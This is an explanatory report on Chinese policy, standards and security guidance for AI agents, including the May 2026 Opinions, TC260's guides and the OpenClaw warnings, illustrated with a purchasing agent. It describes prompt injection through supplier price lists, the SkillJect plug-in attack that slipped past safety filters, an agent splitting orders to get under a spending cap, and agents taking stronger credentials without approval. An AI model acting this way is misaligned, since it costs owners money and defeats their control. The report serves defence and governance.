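# Chinese standards and industry practice for governing AI agents, compared with Western frameworks

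## AI agents and the bodies that write rules for them in China

An AI agent is an AI system that perceives, remembers, decides and acts through tools to complete a task. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots, with software that lets it read files, search databases, fill in forms or make payments. During 2025 and 2026, Chinese ministries, standards committees, research institutes and companies produced many documents about agents, from policies and technical standards to security advice and voluntary pledges. Their legal force varies widely, from binding every company in their scope to binding nobody, and an outsider can rarely judge it from the title.

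### From chatbot to agent

China's official definition of an AI agent dates from 8 May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued their Implementation Opinions on agents (the May 2026 Opinions). The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A chatbot has some of these abilities, since it takes in a question and may remember earlier conversations, but it produces text or images and a person decides what to do with them. An agent takes the action itself, and Geopolitechs gives the examples of placing orders, paying, deleting files and emailing customers.

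A company might use an agent to buy supplies and let it spend up to 5,000 yuan (about 700 US dollars) per order. The agent reads the stock list and finds that printer toner is running low. It retrieves last quarter's prices and delivery times from its memory and plans to get a quotation, compare it with the old price, order, pay, and enter the purchase in the accounts. It then messages the supplier's agent, which quotes a price. Finally, it makes a tool call (a request for outside software to do something) to have a payment service transfer the money. The two agents form a small multi-agent system, although different companies run them and neither company can inspect the other's agent.

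The damage the purchasing agent could do depends largely on its permissions. If the company has written the 5,000 yuan limit only into the agent's instructions, the agent could exceed it through a misreading or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's price list. A payment service that rejects larger sums would block any single payment above the limit, though the agent might still split an 8,000 yuan purchase into two orders. More generally, a CAC official interviewed when the May 2026 Opinions came out attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and high permissions (*Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, translated by Sinocism, 2026).

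### The Chinese terms

Chinese has two families of words for an agent, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy. *Daili* (代理) means a representative or proxy, and China's Civil Code uses it for legal agency, in which one person's acts bind another. *Zhinengti* (智能体), literally an "intelligent entity", stresses the system's independence and does not specify whom it acts for. A hybrid, *zhineng daili* (智能代理, "intelligent agent"), is also used. In October 2025, DigiChina found several of these terms in use, sometimes within a single report, and took this as a sign that the concept had not yet settled.

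Official usage has since moved to *zhinengti*. The word appears in the Chinese text of the May 2026 Opinions, which Sinocism prints beside its translation, and in MIIT's newest notice on the subject, from November 2026. A 2024 government plan for AI standards already lists *zhinengti* as a technology of its own, separate from large models and from "group intelligence", in the English version in *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese textbooks also use the word for the "agent" of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. *智能体基础*, an introductory chapter from Tsinghua University Press, gives their definition as an entity that can perceive its environment and affect it through action.

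That academic definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, but policy documents define agents more narrowly. 中国信息通信研究院、北京大学's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a joint report by a government research institute and Peking University on agents in public administration, defines an agent as a system that perceives, decides independently, calls tools and executes tasks. The May 2026 definition lists memory and interaction instead of tool calls, but the two would classify most products the same way, and both would include the purchasing agent.

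The word *anquan* (安全) is also hard to translate because it covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). CSET's translators choose between the two case by case. Because Chinese uses one word for both, Chinese readers have little reason to wonder, as English readers may, why a cybersecurity committee writes China's main guidance on AI safety.

### Who does what

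China has no single AI regulator. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey for legal practitioners, describes a system in which the central government sets the direction and each ministry acts within its existing powers. CAC, the internet and data regulator, has the leading role. It led the drafting of most Chinese rules on AI, runs the process for companies to file their algorithms with the state, and oversees security assessments. In April 2026 it also began a nationwide enforcement campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings.

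CAC, MIIT and NDRC jointly issued the May 2026 Opinions, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). CAC regulates online content and data, while the other two bodies work largely on economic growth. MIIT regulates telecoms and promotes industry, so it has an interest in both restraining agents and increasing their sales. NDRC is the economic planning agency and supports AI infrastructure.

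The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer protection. In 2026, for example, it publicised cases against businesses that used the DeepSeek name without permission. It also issues national standards with the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The Ministry of Public Security deals with AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime.

Technical committees draft the standards, and the two that matter most for agents are TC260 and TC28. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under CAC's guidance. It also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide. The government released version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC28 covers information technology in general, and its subcommittee SC42 covers AI.

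SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes that subcommittee in unusual detail. SESEC is a European standardisation expert's office in China. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat of SC42, the Chinese counterpart of the international AI standards committee of the same number. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities came to SC42's meetings in December 2025. Company staff draft some of the subcommittee's texts. For example, Alibaba Cloud employees were the main drafters of a proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI, and had also contributed to the international document whose framework they borrowed.

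MIIT also has its own research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which writes standards, tests products and publishes much of the policy thinking on agents. DigiChina reports that in 2025 CAICT worked with more than 20 companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, on a standard for agents that help develop software. In November 2026 it led 20 organisations in launching a self-discipline pact on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). CAICT also provides the secretariat for TC1, MIIT's own AI standards committee, which drafts standards for the ministry's industries rather than for the whole country.

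SC42 wrote the documents on how the purchasing agent should identify itself to the supplier's agent. TC260 gives advice on guarding the purchasing agent against hidden instructions. CAICT might test the product before its owner buys it, and CAC could intervene if the service broke the rules on data or content.

### Kinds of document and their formal status

Laws, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank highest. Next are administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, and then departmental rules, issued by ministries and agencies such as CAC. All three bind companies. A document's title does not reliably show its rank, because both State Council regulations and a single agency's rules can be called "Measures".

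Policy opinions, by contrast, tell officials what to pursue, and officials then turn those aims into programmes, standards or rules. For instance, the State Council's 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy opens by addressing provincial governments and central ministries (CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). The May 2026 Opinions are also policy opinions. A company cannot break them as it can break a law, but they indicate what regulators are likely to ask for next.

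China's national standards have three grades, marked by prefix. A GB standard is mandatory. A GB/T standard is recommended, so companies may ignore it, but Legal 500 notes that regulators often consult such standards when judging whether a company has met its legal duties. A GB/Z document offers technical guidance and is the lightest grade, which suits a technology that is still changing. The seven-part series of June 2026 on how agents identify, find and work with each other has GB/Z status. In *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, Cao (2026) reported it as China's first such national standard, but that description can make it sound more binding than it is. Experts at the SC42 meetings told SESEC that after a trial phase the agent documents might become recommended standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones.

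Below the national level, ministries issue industry standards, which under the Standardization Law are recommended only. Associations issue group standards, which their members and anyone else may adopt. Two group standards for agents appeared in late 2025. *智能体行为安全要求* (China Software Industry Association [中国软件行业协会], 2025) sets security requirements for agent behavior. *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (Internet Society of China [中国互联网协会], 2025) covers the abilities agents need in different uses. TC260 also publishes practice guides, short documents of security advice that it can finish much faster than a national standard.

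| Kind of document | Issuer | Formal status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding | Internet Information Services Measures |
| Departmental rule | CAC, MIIT and other ministries | Binding | Interim Measures on generative AI services |
| Policy opinion | State Council or ministries | Direction to officials | May 2026 Opinions |
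| GB | SAMR and SAC | Mandatory | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| GB/T | SAMR and SAC | Recommended | GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing AI risk management |
| GB/Z | SAMR and SAC | Guidance | GB/Z 185-2026, on agent interconnection |
| Industry standard | A ministry, for its own sector | Recommended | Draft specification on data collection for robots |
| Group standard | An association | Voluntary | T/SIA 065-2025, on the security of agents' actions |
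| Practice guide | TC260 | Advice | Security guides for users and developers |

Counts of Chinese AI standards depend on what they include. In December 2025, SESEC put the planned system at 344 standards (136 national and 208 industry), including projects still being drafted. In August 2026, an MIIT official said China had formulated nearly 200 "key" standards, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Only a small share of either total concerns agents.

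### The rules that already apply

China has no law devoted to agents, but existing rules apply whenever an agent does something they regulate. Legal 500 lists the main ones. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply to any system that touches networks, important data or personal information. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover agents that personalise what users see, and these rules let users opt out. The 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" cover synthetic voices and images, and the 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services that produce content for the public. Since September 2025, providers must label AI-generated content. Since March 2026, developers must submit highly autonomous decision systems to outside ethics experts if the systems are for settings with risks to safety or health.

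If the purchasing agent stores the names and phone numbers of the supplier's sales staff, the personal information law applies. The generative AI measures concern services to the public, so they probably do not apply if only the company's own employees use the agent. None of these rules was designed to settle how much an agent may spend without asking. Legal 500 similarly complains that the scattered rules deal poorly with the user's loss of control over an agent and with who is then liable.

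As of November 2026, China still had no law on AI agents. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official documents that runs to late October, lists only one with agents in its title, the May 2026 Opinions. The index is incomplete (it omits the 2026 AI ethics review measures), so it is weak evidence alone, but Legal 500 also found no law on agents and no general AI law. A general law may come, since the State Council promised in its 2026 legislative plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. However, no official draft has appeared, and scholars wrote the two well-known drafts in circulation.

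In July 2026 CAC published a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, an administrative regulation in force since 2000, and took comments until 2 August. The draft would require anyone offering an internet information service to get approval from the telecoms authority first. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, the law professor Wang Limei says that these services now extend to agents. That is one scholar's comment on a draft, and it does not settle which agents would need approval.

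The other text, a notice MIIT issued on 6 November 2026, is already official. It covers phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent, according to 周 (2026), *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A ministry notice ranks below a departmental rule, but this one works through the network access licence that device makers already need. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a report in the National Business Daily, lists the conditions. Devices must pass a test of compatibility between agent and hardware, as well as checks on fraud risk. Their agents should carry a unique identity code modelled on the June interconnection series, and manufacturers must report major changes to the ministry and have the device retested. The notice doesn't cover agents that run on a company's server, such as the purchasing agent.

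## The Chinese government's policy: deploy agents widely, within set limits

In August 2025, China's State Council set a target in its AI+ policy for smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The May 2026 Opinions are largely a plan for meeting that target safely, and the CAC official whose interview Sinocism translated described them as a concrete measure for carrying out the AI+ policy. The target is loose because it counts devices and agents together. If most people bought new phones, China might come close to meeting it with few agents doing real work. Local governments have still adopted the target. Chongqing's five-year AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90 percent figure.

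### The case for wide use

The purchasing agent saves more time than an agent that can only read its owner's files, because it can also reach the supplier's agent, a payment service and the accounting software. Each of these has to recognise the agent and accept its requests, and no single company can arrange that for a whole economy. This is why Geopolitechs reads the Opinions as a plan for future digital infrastructure, with the state helping to supply the shared parts.

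On this view, agents can spread only if they are safe. A company that cannot tell a supplier's real agent from a fake one has good reason not to connect its bank account, and a flaw in shared software could hurt a whole industry at once. The Opinions therefore make safety, reliability and trustworthiness baseline requirements at every stage, from research to deployment.

The policy also gives cautious organisations permission to start using agents. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), says it gives government bodies, state-owned firms and technology platforms a policy basis for pilots. Wang adds that shared technical foundations would save developers from building the same things repeatedly.

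### What the Opinions contain

The Opinions open with four principles. Agents should be safe and controllable. They should spread in an orderly way, under rules that fit existing law and set clear red lines. Innovation should drive development. Development should also follow practical need, starting with typical uses and moving "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", in Sinocism's translation.

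Of the 38 numbered points that follow, four are on technical foundations, ten on security, 19 on applications and five on the growth of the industry. The points on applications, which make up half the total, describe things agents should do.

The points on foundations cover better models and training data, and research on planning, long-term memory and cooperation among agents. They also cover tools that detect abnormal behaviour, block it and help a system recover. The three agencies want common standards for the interfaces between agents and other software, and propose exploring platforms where agents would register.

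Under the first security points, developers should build rules and guardrails into the product, keep agents within the permissions users have granted, and distinguish between decisions only the user may take, decisions an agent may take with permission, and decisions it may take alone. Agents should also follow "mainstream societal values" and must not use their human-like manner to make children or elderly people dependent on them. Other points cover attacks, data leaks and the supply chain, meaning the outside models, interfaces and add-on tools a company uses to build an agent. A faulty add-on that reads price lists would be a supply-chain risk for the purchasing agent.

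The nineteen application areas range from scientific research to farming, tourism and elderly care. Some uses are modest, such as grading homework or answering customers at night, but others affect people's rights or physical safety. The agencies want agents to help dispatch electricity, screen credit applications, plan medical treatment, review evidence for courts and assist officials who approve applications. They also list moderating online content and guiding public opinion under "information services". In *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's data protection office calls the policy a typical top-down approach and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up framework, issued in January 2026.

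The wording is more tentative for some uses than others. In Geopolitechs' translation, the agencies would "develop" agents for factories, transport and finance, but mostly "explore" them for courts, public safety and government approvals. This partly fits the principle of easy things first, but it does not closely match the level of risk. Power dispatching is among the uses to "develop", and a mistake there could cut off a city's electricity.

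### How the tiers work

The Opinions' main way to limit risk is tiered governance, which sorts agents by where people use them and what effects they could have. The same language model could therefore be subject to strict control in a hospital and light control in an office.

In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the sector's own regulator first decide which uses to permit. They may then require filing with the state, as well as testing before or during use. If an agent already in use proves unsafe, they may order a recall. The Opinions tie all these measures to existing laws, regulations and security standards, so a regulator would still need a legal basis outside the Opinions to impose them on a company.

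For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on lighter methods. Companies assess their own compliance and report information, platforms that host or distribute agents enforce their own rules, and industry bodies set norms for their members. Here the government mainly contributes better tools for evaluation and testing.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors or give any threshold, such as a sum of money or a number of users, at which an agent would move up a tier. Geopolitechs expects much stricter treatment for agents in finance, healthcare, government approvals, courts and public security, and infers that companies in those sectors will have to compete on safety evidence as well as model quality. The agencies' support for mandatory standards in sectors "such as" healthcare, transport, media and public security may also indicate which sectors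 they consider sensitive. Finance is not named, but the words "such as" leave the list open.

The purchasing agent does office work, so it most likely belongs in the lower tier. Its developer would check it against the rules without needing a regulator's approval first. The 5,000 yuan limit supports that placement because it keeps the loss from any one order small. The case for the lower tier would be much weaker if the owner raised the limit to 5 million yuan or had the agent run public tenders, which the Opinions list as a separate application area.

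A medical agent in use in Beijing belongs at the other end. Tiantan Hospital produces 400 to 500 brain CT reports a day, and reading one scan by hand takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to 央视新闻's *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026). The hospital's agent drafts a report in under a minute, with an overall accuracy of nearly 90 percent. If that means roughly one draft in ten contains an error, doctors have to correct about 40 to 50 reports a day. The head of radiology says doctors recheck every draft. Under the Opinions, health regulators and CAC could decide whether such an agent may send out reports or only draft them.

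An industry guide from June 2026, written by Xinhuanet (the state news agency's website), CAICT and others, gives more detail on both cases. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes its contents. In medicine, an agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor. In financial services, a person must review every operation that moves funds. That rule probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent, because a toner order is not a financial service, but the guide also calls for human review of high-risk operations in general.

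The guide grades an agent's defences on five levels, whereas the Opinions grade its use. Level 1 means basic protection, level 4 covers cooperation between agents across organisations, and level 5 means defence against advanced, persistent attacks. The purchasing agent deals with another company's agent, so it might need fairly advanced defences even though its use falls in the lightly regulated tier.

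### Credit ratings for companies

Light regulation works only if companies have some reason to behave well. Besides self-discipline, the Opinions propose a voluntary credit evaluation scheme, in which industry organisations would rate developers, platforms and service providers. The scheme targets misconduct such as abuse of the technology, false advertising, pushing users into purchases and hiding defects. If the purchasing agent's developer knew that the agent sometimes split large orders to get under the limit but didn't disclose it, the developer's rating should fall.

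A company with defects to hide has little reason to join. The scheme could still matter if large buyers or app stores refused to deal with unrated companies, but the Opinions do not require them to.

CAC's July 2026 draft of the revised Internet Information Services Measures includes a harsher mechanism, a list of seriously dishonest operators whom authorities could restrict or ban from providing internet information services. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that this would catch offenders who now close one company and carry on through another. An agent provider could be listed whether or not it had joined the voluntary scheme, if its product counted as an internet information service.

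### Independence from foreign technology

If agents become infrastructure, it matters who controls the chips, operating systems and models they run on. Geopolitechs concludes that China does not want to depend entirely on foreign technology for these. In the Opinions, this aim appears mostly as support for open-source software. The agencies want Chinese open-source communities to make agents compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and models.

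The government's plan for AI in manufacturing, *“人工智能+制造”专项行动实施意见* (2026), is more explicit and sets the goal of a secure and reliable supply of core AI technology by 2027. The government is also concerned about foreign ownership. In late April 2026, Caixin reports, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based agent startup, and ordered the companies to undo the deal. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing, interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents a strategically sensitive industry.

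The Opinions encourage Chinese companies to sell agents abroad and adapt them to local law, and they call for an active part in writing international standards, so the policy is not a plan for isolation. Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on common protocols for agents, according to Geopolitechs. It also warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the network of agents, much as the internet has splintered.

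### What has followed since May

Much of the follow-up has come as standards. An official of the standards institute CESI told 周 in July that, after the June series on interconnection, the next gaps to fill are standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them. Both would be directly relevant to the purchasing agent. SAMR and MIIT are also coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, including safety standards for finance, education and health, according to 祝's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026). MIIT's planned industry standards include one on agent interfaces and one on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, according to 雷达财经's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026).

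Beijing's city government followed with ten measures on agents, described in the Science and Technology Daily report *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (孙, 2026). Most of them promote the industry. A city official promised up to 30 million yuan (about 4 million US dollars) for qualifying projects, such as installing computing power or upgrading software with AI. The measures also support agent protocols and development frameworks under Chinese control. The city commits only to "explore" a mechanism for tiered supervision, which suggests that officials had not yet worked out the tiers in practice. Meanwhile, it continues to enforce older rules. In this year's campaign against unlawful AI applications, the city acted against 57 apps and 2,337 accounts, but these figures cover all kinds of AI services.

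MIIT's November notice on phones and other devices with preinstalled agents is the most concrete step so far. Besides the tests and identity codes, it regulates updates. *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), an article from People's Daily Online (人民网), reports that a manufacturer upgrading an agent over the internet must send MIIT a plan and later a report, and that experts must assess the upgrade before its formal release to users. App stores must also get developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. Agents may not operate an app without its developer's agreement.

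MIIT controls phone assistants through a licence, even though the Opinions' tiers would seem to put such everyday products under light regulation. One likely reason is that a phone agent can read messages and make payments for millions of people, so its potential impact is large even if each task is ordinary. The notice fits the lawyer Sarah Zhao's view, in *China's new AI rules*, that China is moving from broad principles towards detailed, operational rules based on risk. The Opinions themselves set no thresholds and list no sectors, so they are still closer to broad principles.

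### Deploying first and governing along the way

Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". One criticism of this approach is that the government has set a date and a number for adoption but no comparable target for safety, so officials have a clearer reason to spread agents than to hold them back. Some promoters of agents concede that the rules lag. In a speech that 祝 reports, Han Xia, of an MIIT advisory committee, called 2026 a strategic window for large-scale deployment, but said that a clear technical architecture, unified identity protocols and complete security rules were still missing. The engineer Wu Hequan explained why catching up may be hard. Regulators could decide whether an app went on sale, Wu said in remarks that 人民网 quotes, but an agent keeps learning and can call on other agents, which makes it difficult to say who is responsible.

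The best reply is that rules written before anyone uses a technology tend to address the wrong risks. China's own record partly supports this. Its 2023 measures on generative AI dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, as Zhao notes, and gave little guidance once systems began to act. Anyone drafting rules for chatbots would probably not have thought to ask whether one company's agent may operate another company's app. In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu makes the general case for treating AI policy as a series of experiments, in which government, companies, researchers and the public revise the rules as they learn. The Opinions provide for something similar, with pilots, monitoring and "dynamic adjustment".

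According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts also argue that the worst scenarios depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can cap its computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. The 5,000 yuan limit is one such cap, but it relies on the agent having only the permissions its owner gave it. 人民网 reports that the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned in November that agents may find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user, leaving no record of approval.

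Learning from use makes most sense where mistakes are small and people can fix them. A wrong toner order costs a few thousand yuan, and the supplier may take the goods back, but a missed bleed on a brain scan can kill the patient. The upper tier is for cases like the brain scan, and regulators are supposed to decide which uses to permit there before companies deploy. But Tiantan Hospital introduced its agent in the first half of 2026, and in July SAMR and MIIT were still working on national safety standards for AI in health.

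## TC260's security guidance for agents

The May 2026 Opinions tell developers to keep agents within the permissions users have granted, but don't explain how. Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. In 2026 it published a practice guide for people and organisations that install agents, a 90-page research report, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. TC260 treats agents largely as a security problem, because they hold permissions and outsiders can manipulate them.

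The purchasing agent reads a supplier's price list with a language model, which does not reliably separate information from instructions, and it can also make payments. A prompt injection can therefore cost its owner money. A hidden instruction can also mislead a chatbot, but the result is a bad answer that a person may still catch. A conventional payment program can move money, but it follows fixed code, so an instruction hidden in the price list has no effect on it.

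No developer can promise that a language model will ignore every misleading text. Much of the protection therefore has to sit outside the model, in what the agent can reach, whose credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) it uses, and how quickly someone can cut it off.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI security, WG9, at its meetings in Zhuhai in spring 2026, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory chairs it. The group's 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, so some Western companies can follow and discuss the drafts from inside the group.

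### OpenClaw and the first warnings

OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, prompted much of this activity. Its use has grown explosively since its release in November 2025, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Users send it tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can compile research, draft emails or coordinate schedules. To do this, it needs deep access to a computer. AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, describes it as a hub that connects a language model to the computer's files, browser and command line, with system-level permissions.

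Chinese users nicknamed OpenClaw the "lobster" and adopted it quickly. AIIA reports that leading AI companies and cloud providers offered one-click installation and hosted versions, and that organisations in finance, manufacturing and government began pilots. Several local governments offered financial incentives for projects built on OpenClaw and similar software, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026).

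Security agencies had already raised concerns about OpenClaw. NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* reports one official warning on 5 February, in which an industrial cybersecurity team said that badly configured installations could expose organisations to attack. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued a broader alert on 10 March. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) explains that the default security settings were so weak that an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system. Caixin reports that CNCERT pointed to existing cases of prompt injection, malicious plug-ins and operational errors. Operational errors can do serious damage without an attacker, because an agent with full access to a computer may misunderstand its user.

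In those same days, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, according to sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, is stronger than the warnings Bloomberg's sources described. The article also reports that MIIT's vulnerability database published its own security guidelines and that the central bank warned about AI in the financial sector.

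Fuller advice followed on 22 March, when CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China jointly issued guidance on OpenClaw. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) reports that it addresses individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and notes that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. According to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026), the guidance advises ordinary users to install the agent on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center and others release OpenClaw security best practices* (2026) adds that they should not run the agent with administrator rights or keep sensitive data where the agent can access it.

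Following this advice strictly would remove much of the reason for having an agent, because one that can't see its owner's mail or files has little to work with. Running the purchasing agent on a separate machine could still protect the owner's other files, such as payroll, if an attacker took over the agent. But the agent would still need prices, supplier contacts and its most dangerous permission, the ability to pay.

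Local governments offered subsidies because they wanted new businesses, while central authorities issued warnings because they wanted to keep a poorly secured program off state and bank computers. Still, some local officials were paying for OpenClaw projects before the national guidance for users and developers existed.

### The July guide, stage by stage

TC260 published a draft practice guide on "OpenClaw-type" agents on 31 March. It took comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice* (2026). It released the final text on 1 July as *Security Guidelines for the Deployment and Use of Intelligent Agents*, a fast turnaround for a standards committee.

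The final title no longer mentions OpenClaw, so it fits the purchasing agent regardless of who made it. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes the draft as covering open-source agents like OpenClaw, so a company that had bought a closed commercial product could have concluded that the advice didn't apply to it.

The guide is for individuals and organisations, and it divides an agent's life into assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning. USITO, a trade body for American technology companies in China, reports in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* that TC260 wants each stage to comply with existing law, chiefly the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information and the regulations on network data.

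**Assessment.** Before giving the agent access to anything, its owner can work out the worst it could do if misled. The limit of 5,000 yuan per order would still let the agent spend 200,000 yuan on 40 orders in one night if the number of orders isn't limited. Based on the OpenClaw alerts, the owner might also check the default settings and where any plug-ins came from. An owner who finds the risks unacceptable can still decide not to install the agent.

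**Deployment.** The owner now turns those answers into settings. AIIA reports that organisations in the Chinese pilots of OpenClaw-type agents ran the software on their own systems, isolated it on internal networks and gave it as few permissions as possible. The owner could let the purchasing agent read the stock list but not change it, and give it a payment credential with daily and per-order caps. The agent can't be fully isolated because it has to reach the supplier's agent.

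**Operation.** An agent that was safe at first may become unsafe when its developer updates the model, someone installs a new plug-in, or a supplier changes its bank details. The owner therefore needs to watch what the agent does and keep records. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but the owner can't tell from a log of connections why the agent chose a supplier. To find out, the owner would also have to keep the quotations the agent read and the messages it exchanged.

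**Decommissioning.** An agent can still pose risks after it stops running, but companies can easily neglect this stage because the agent looks harmless. Its payment credential may still work, and its memory may hold the phone numbers of the supplier's staff, which the personal information law requires the company to delete once it no longer needs them. The supplier's agent may also keep accepting messages from anyone who presents the retired agent's identity.

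AIIA's own guide, by CAICT, Tencent's cloud business and others, covers deployment, use and taking the agent offline. Its three principles are trustworthy operations, controllable permissions and traceable risks. TC260's version makes assessment a separate stage, so the decision about whether to install the agent comes before the decision about how to install it.

A guide for deployers only helps with risks they can control. A small company can set a payment cap, but it can't inspect the language model or search a plug-in for hidden code. Their makers would have to do that, and CAC has proposed a mandatory standard that would also apply to manufacturers and developers.

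### The research report and its eleven threats

While the guide was still in draft, TC260 published a longer study of the safety and security of autonomous agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises the study. Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, is a member of WG9.

The study identifies 11 distinct threats across four capabilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and matches them with countermeasures. The purchasing agent uses perception to read the price list, planning to decide to compare quotations before ordering, memory to recall last quarter's prices, and action to make the payment. An attacker can target any of these capabilities, and defending one may not protect the others. For instance, filtering incoming price lists won't help if someone has already altered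 the stored prices.

Most of the threats are near-term and practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others. For example, the supplier's agent might mistakenly quote ten times the correct price. If the purchasing agent saves that as the normal price, it might accept a quotation of five times the correct price the next month because it looks low by comparison.

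The countermeasures include limits on an agent's behaviour and autonomy, and mechanisms for intervening in a running system. AI Safety in China interprets these as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. That may be right, but the measures are weak evidence of it because an owner also needs them to defend against ordinary hackers. Framework 3.0, released five months later, is much clearer about this concern.

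TC260's researchers also propose eight new standards and prioritize six for the next one to two years. The first of the six is a basic security framework for agents. Other proposals cover security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agent applications by security level. The classification standard could be especially useful because the May 2026 Opinions give no thresholds for their tiers.

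Chinese research from the same months supports TC260's attention to plug-ins. In the SkillJect experiment, described in the newsletter, researchers attacked coding agents through add-on packages that looked like ordinary workflow aids. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 percent for a crude direct injection. Safety filters caught openly malicious instructions but missed those that resembled routine steps. A convenient free tool for reading price lists could therefore be a bigger danger to the purchasing agent's owner than a suspicious message.

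Some research also supports intervening after something has gone wrong. Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects an incident while an agent is running, guides the agent in containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In their tests, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at detecting, repairing and eradicating problems. But AIR makes repairs through the agent's own tools, so it is better suited to an agent that has made a mistake than to one that an attacker still controls.

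### Four classes of agent risk in Framework 3.0

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It wrote the framework with research institutes, companies and other bodies, including CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The Framework covers all of AI and sorts AI risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from how people use it, and derivative risks from its effects on society. Agents have their own heading under application risks, where TC260 lists four classes of risk.

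| Class of risk | What it includes | Example with the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, false identities, excessive permissions | An impostor uses the agent's credential to place orders |
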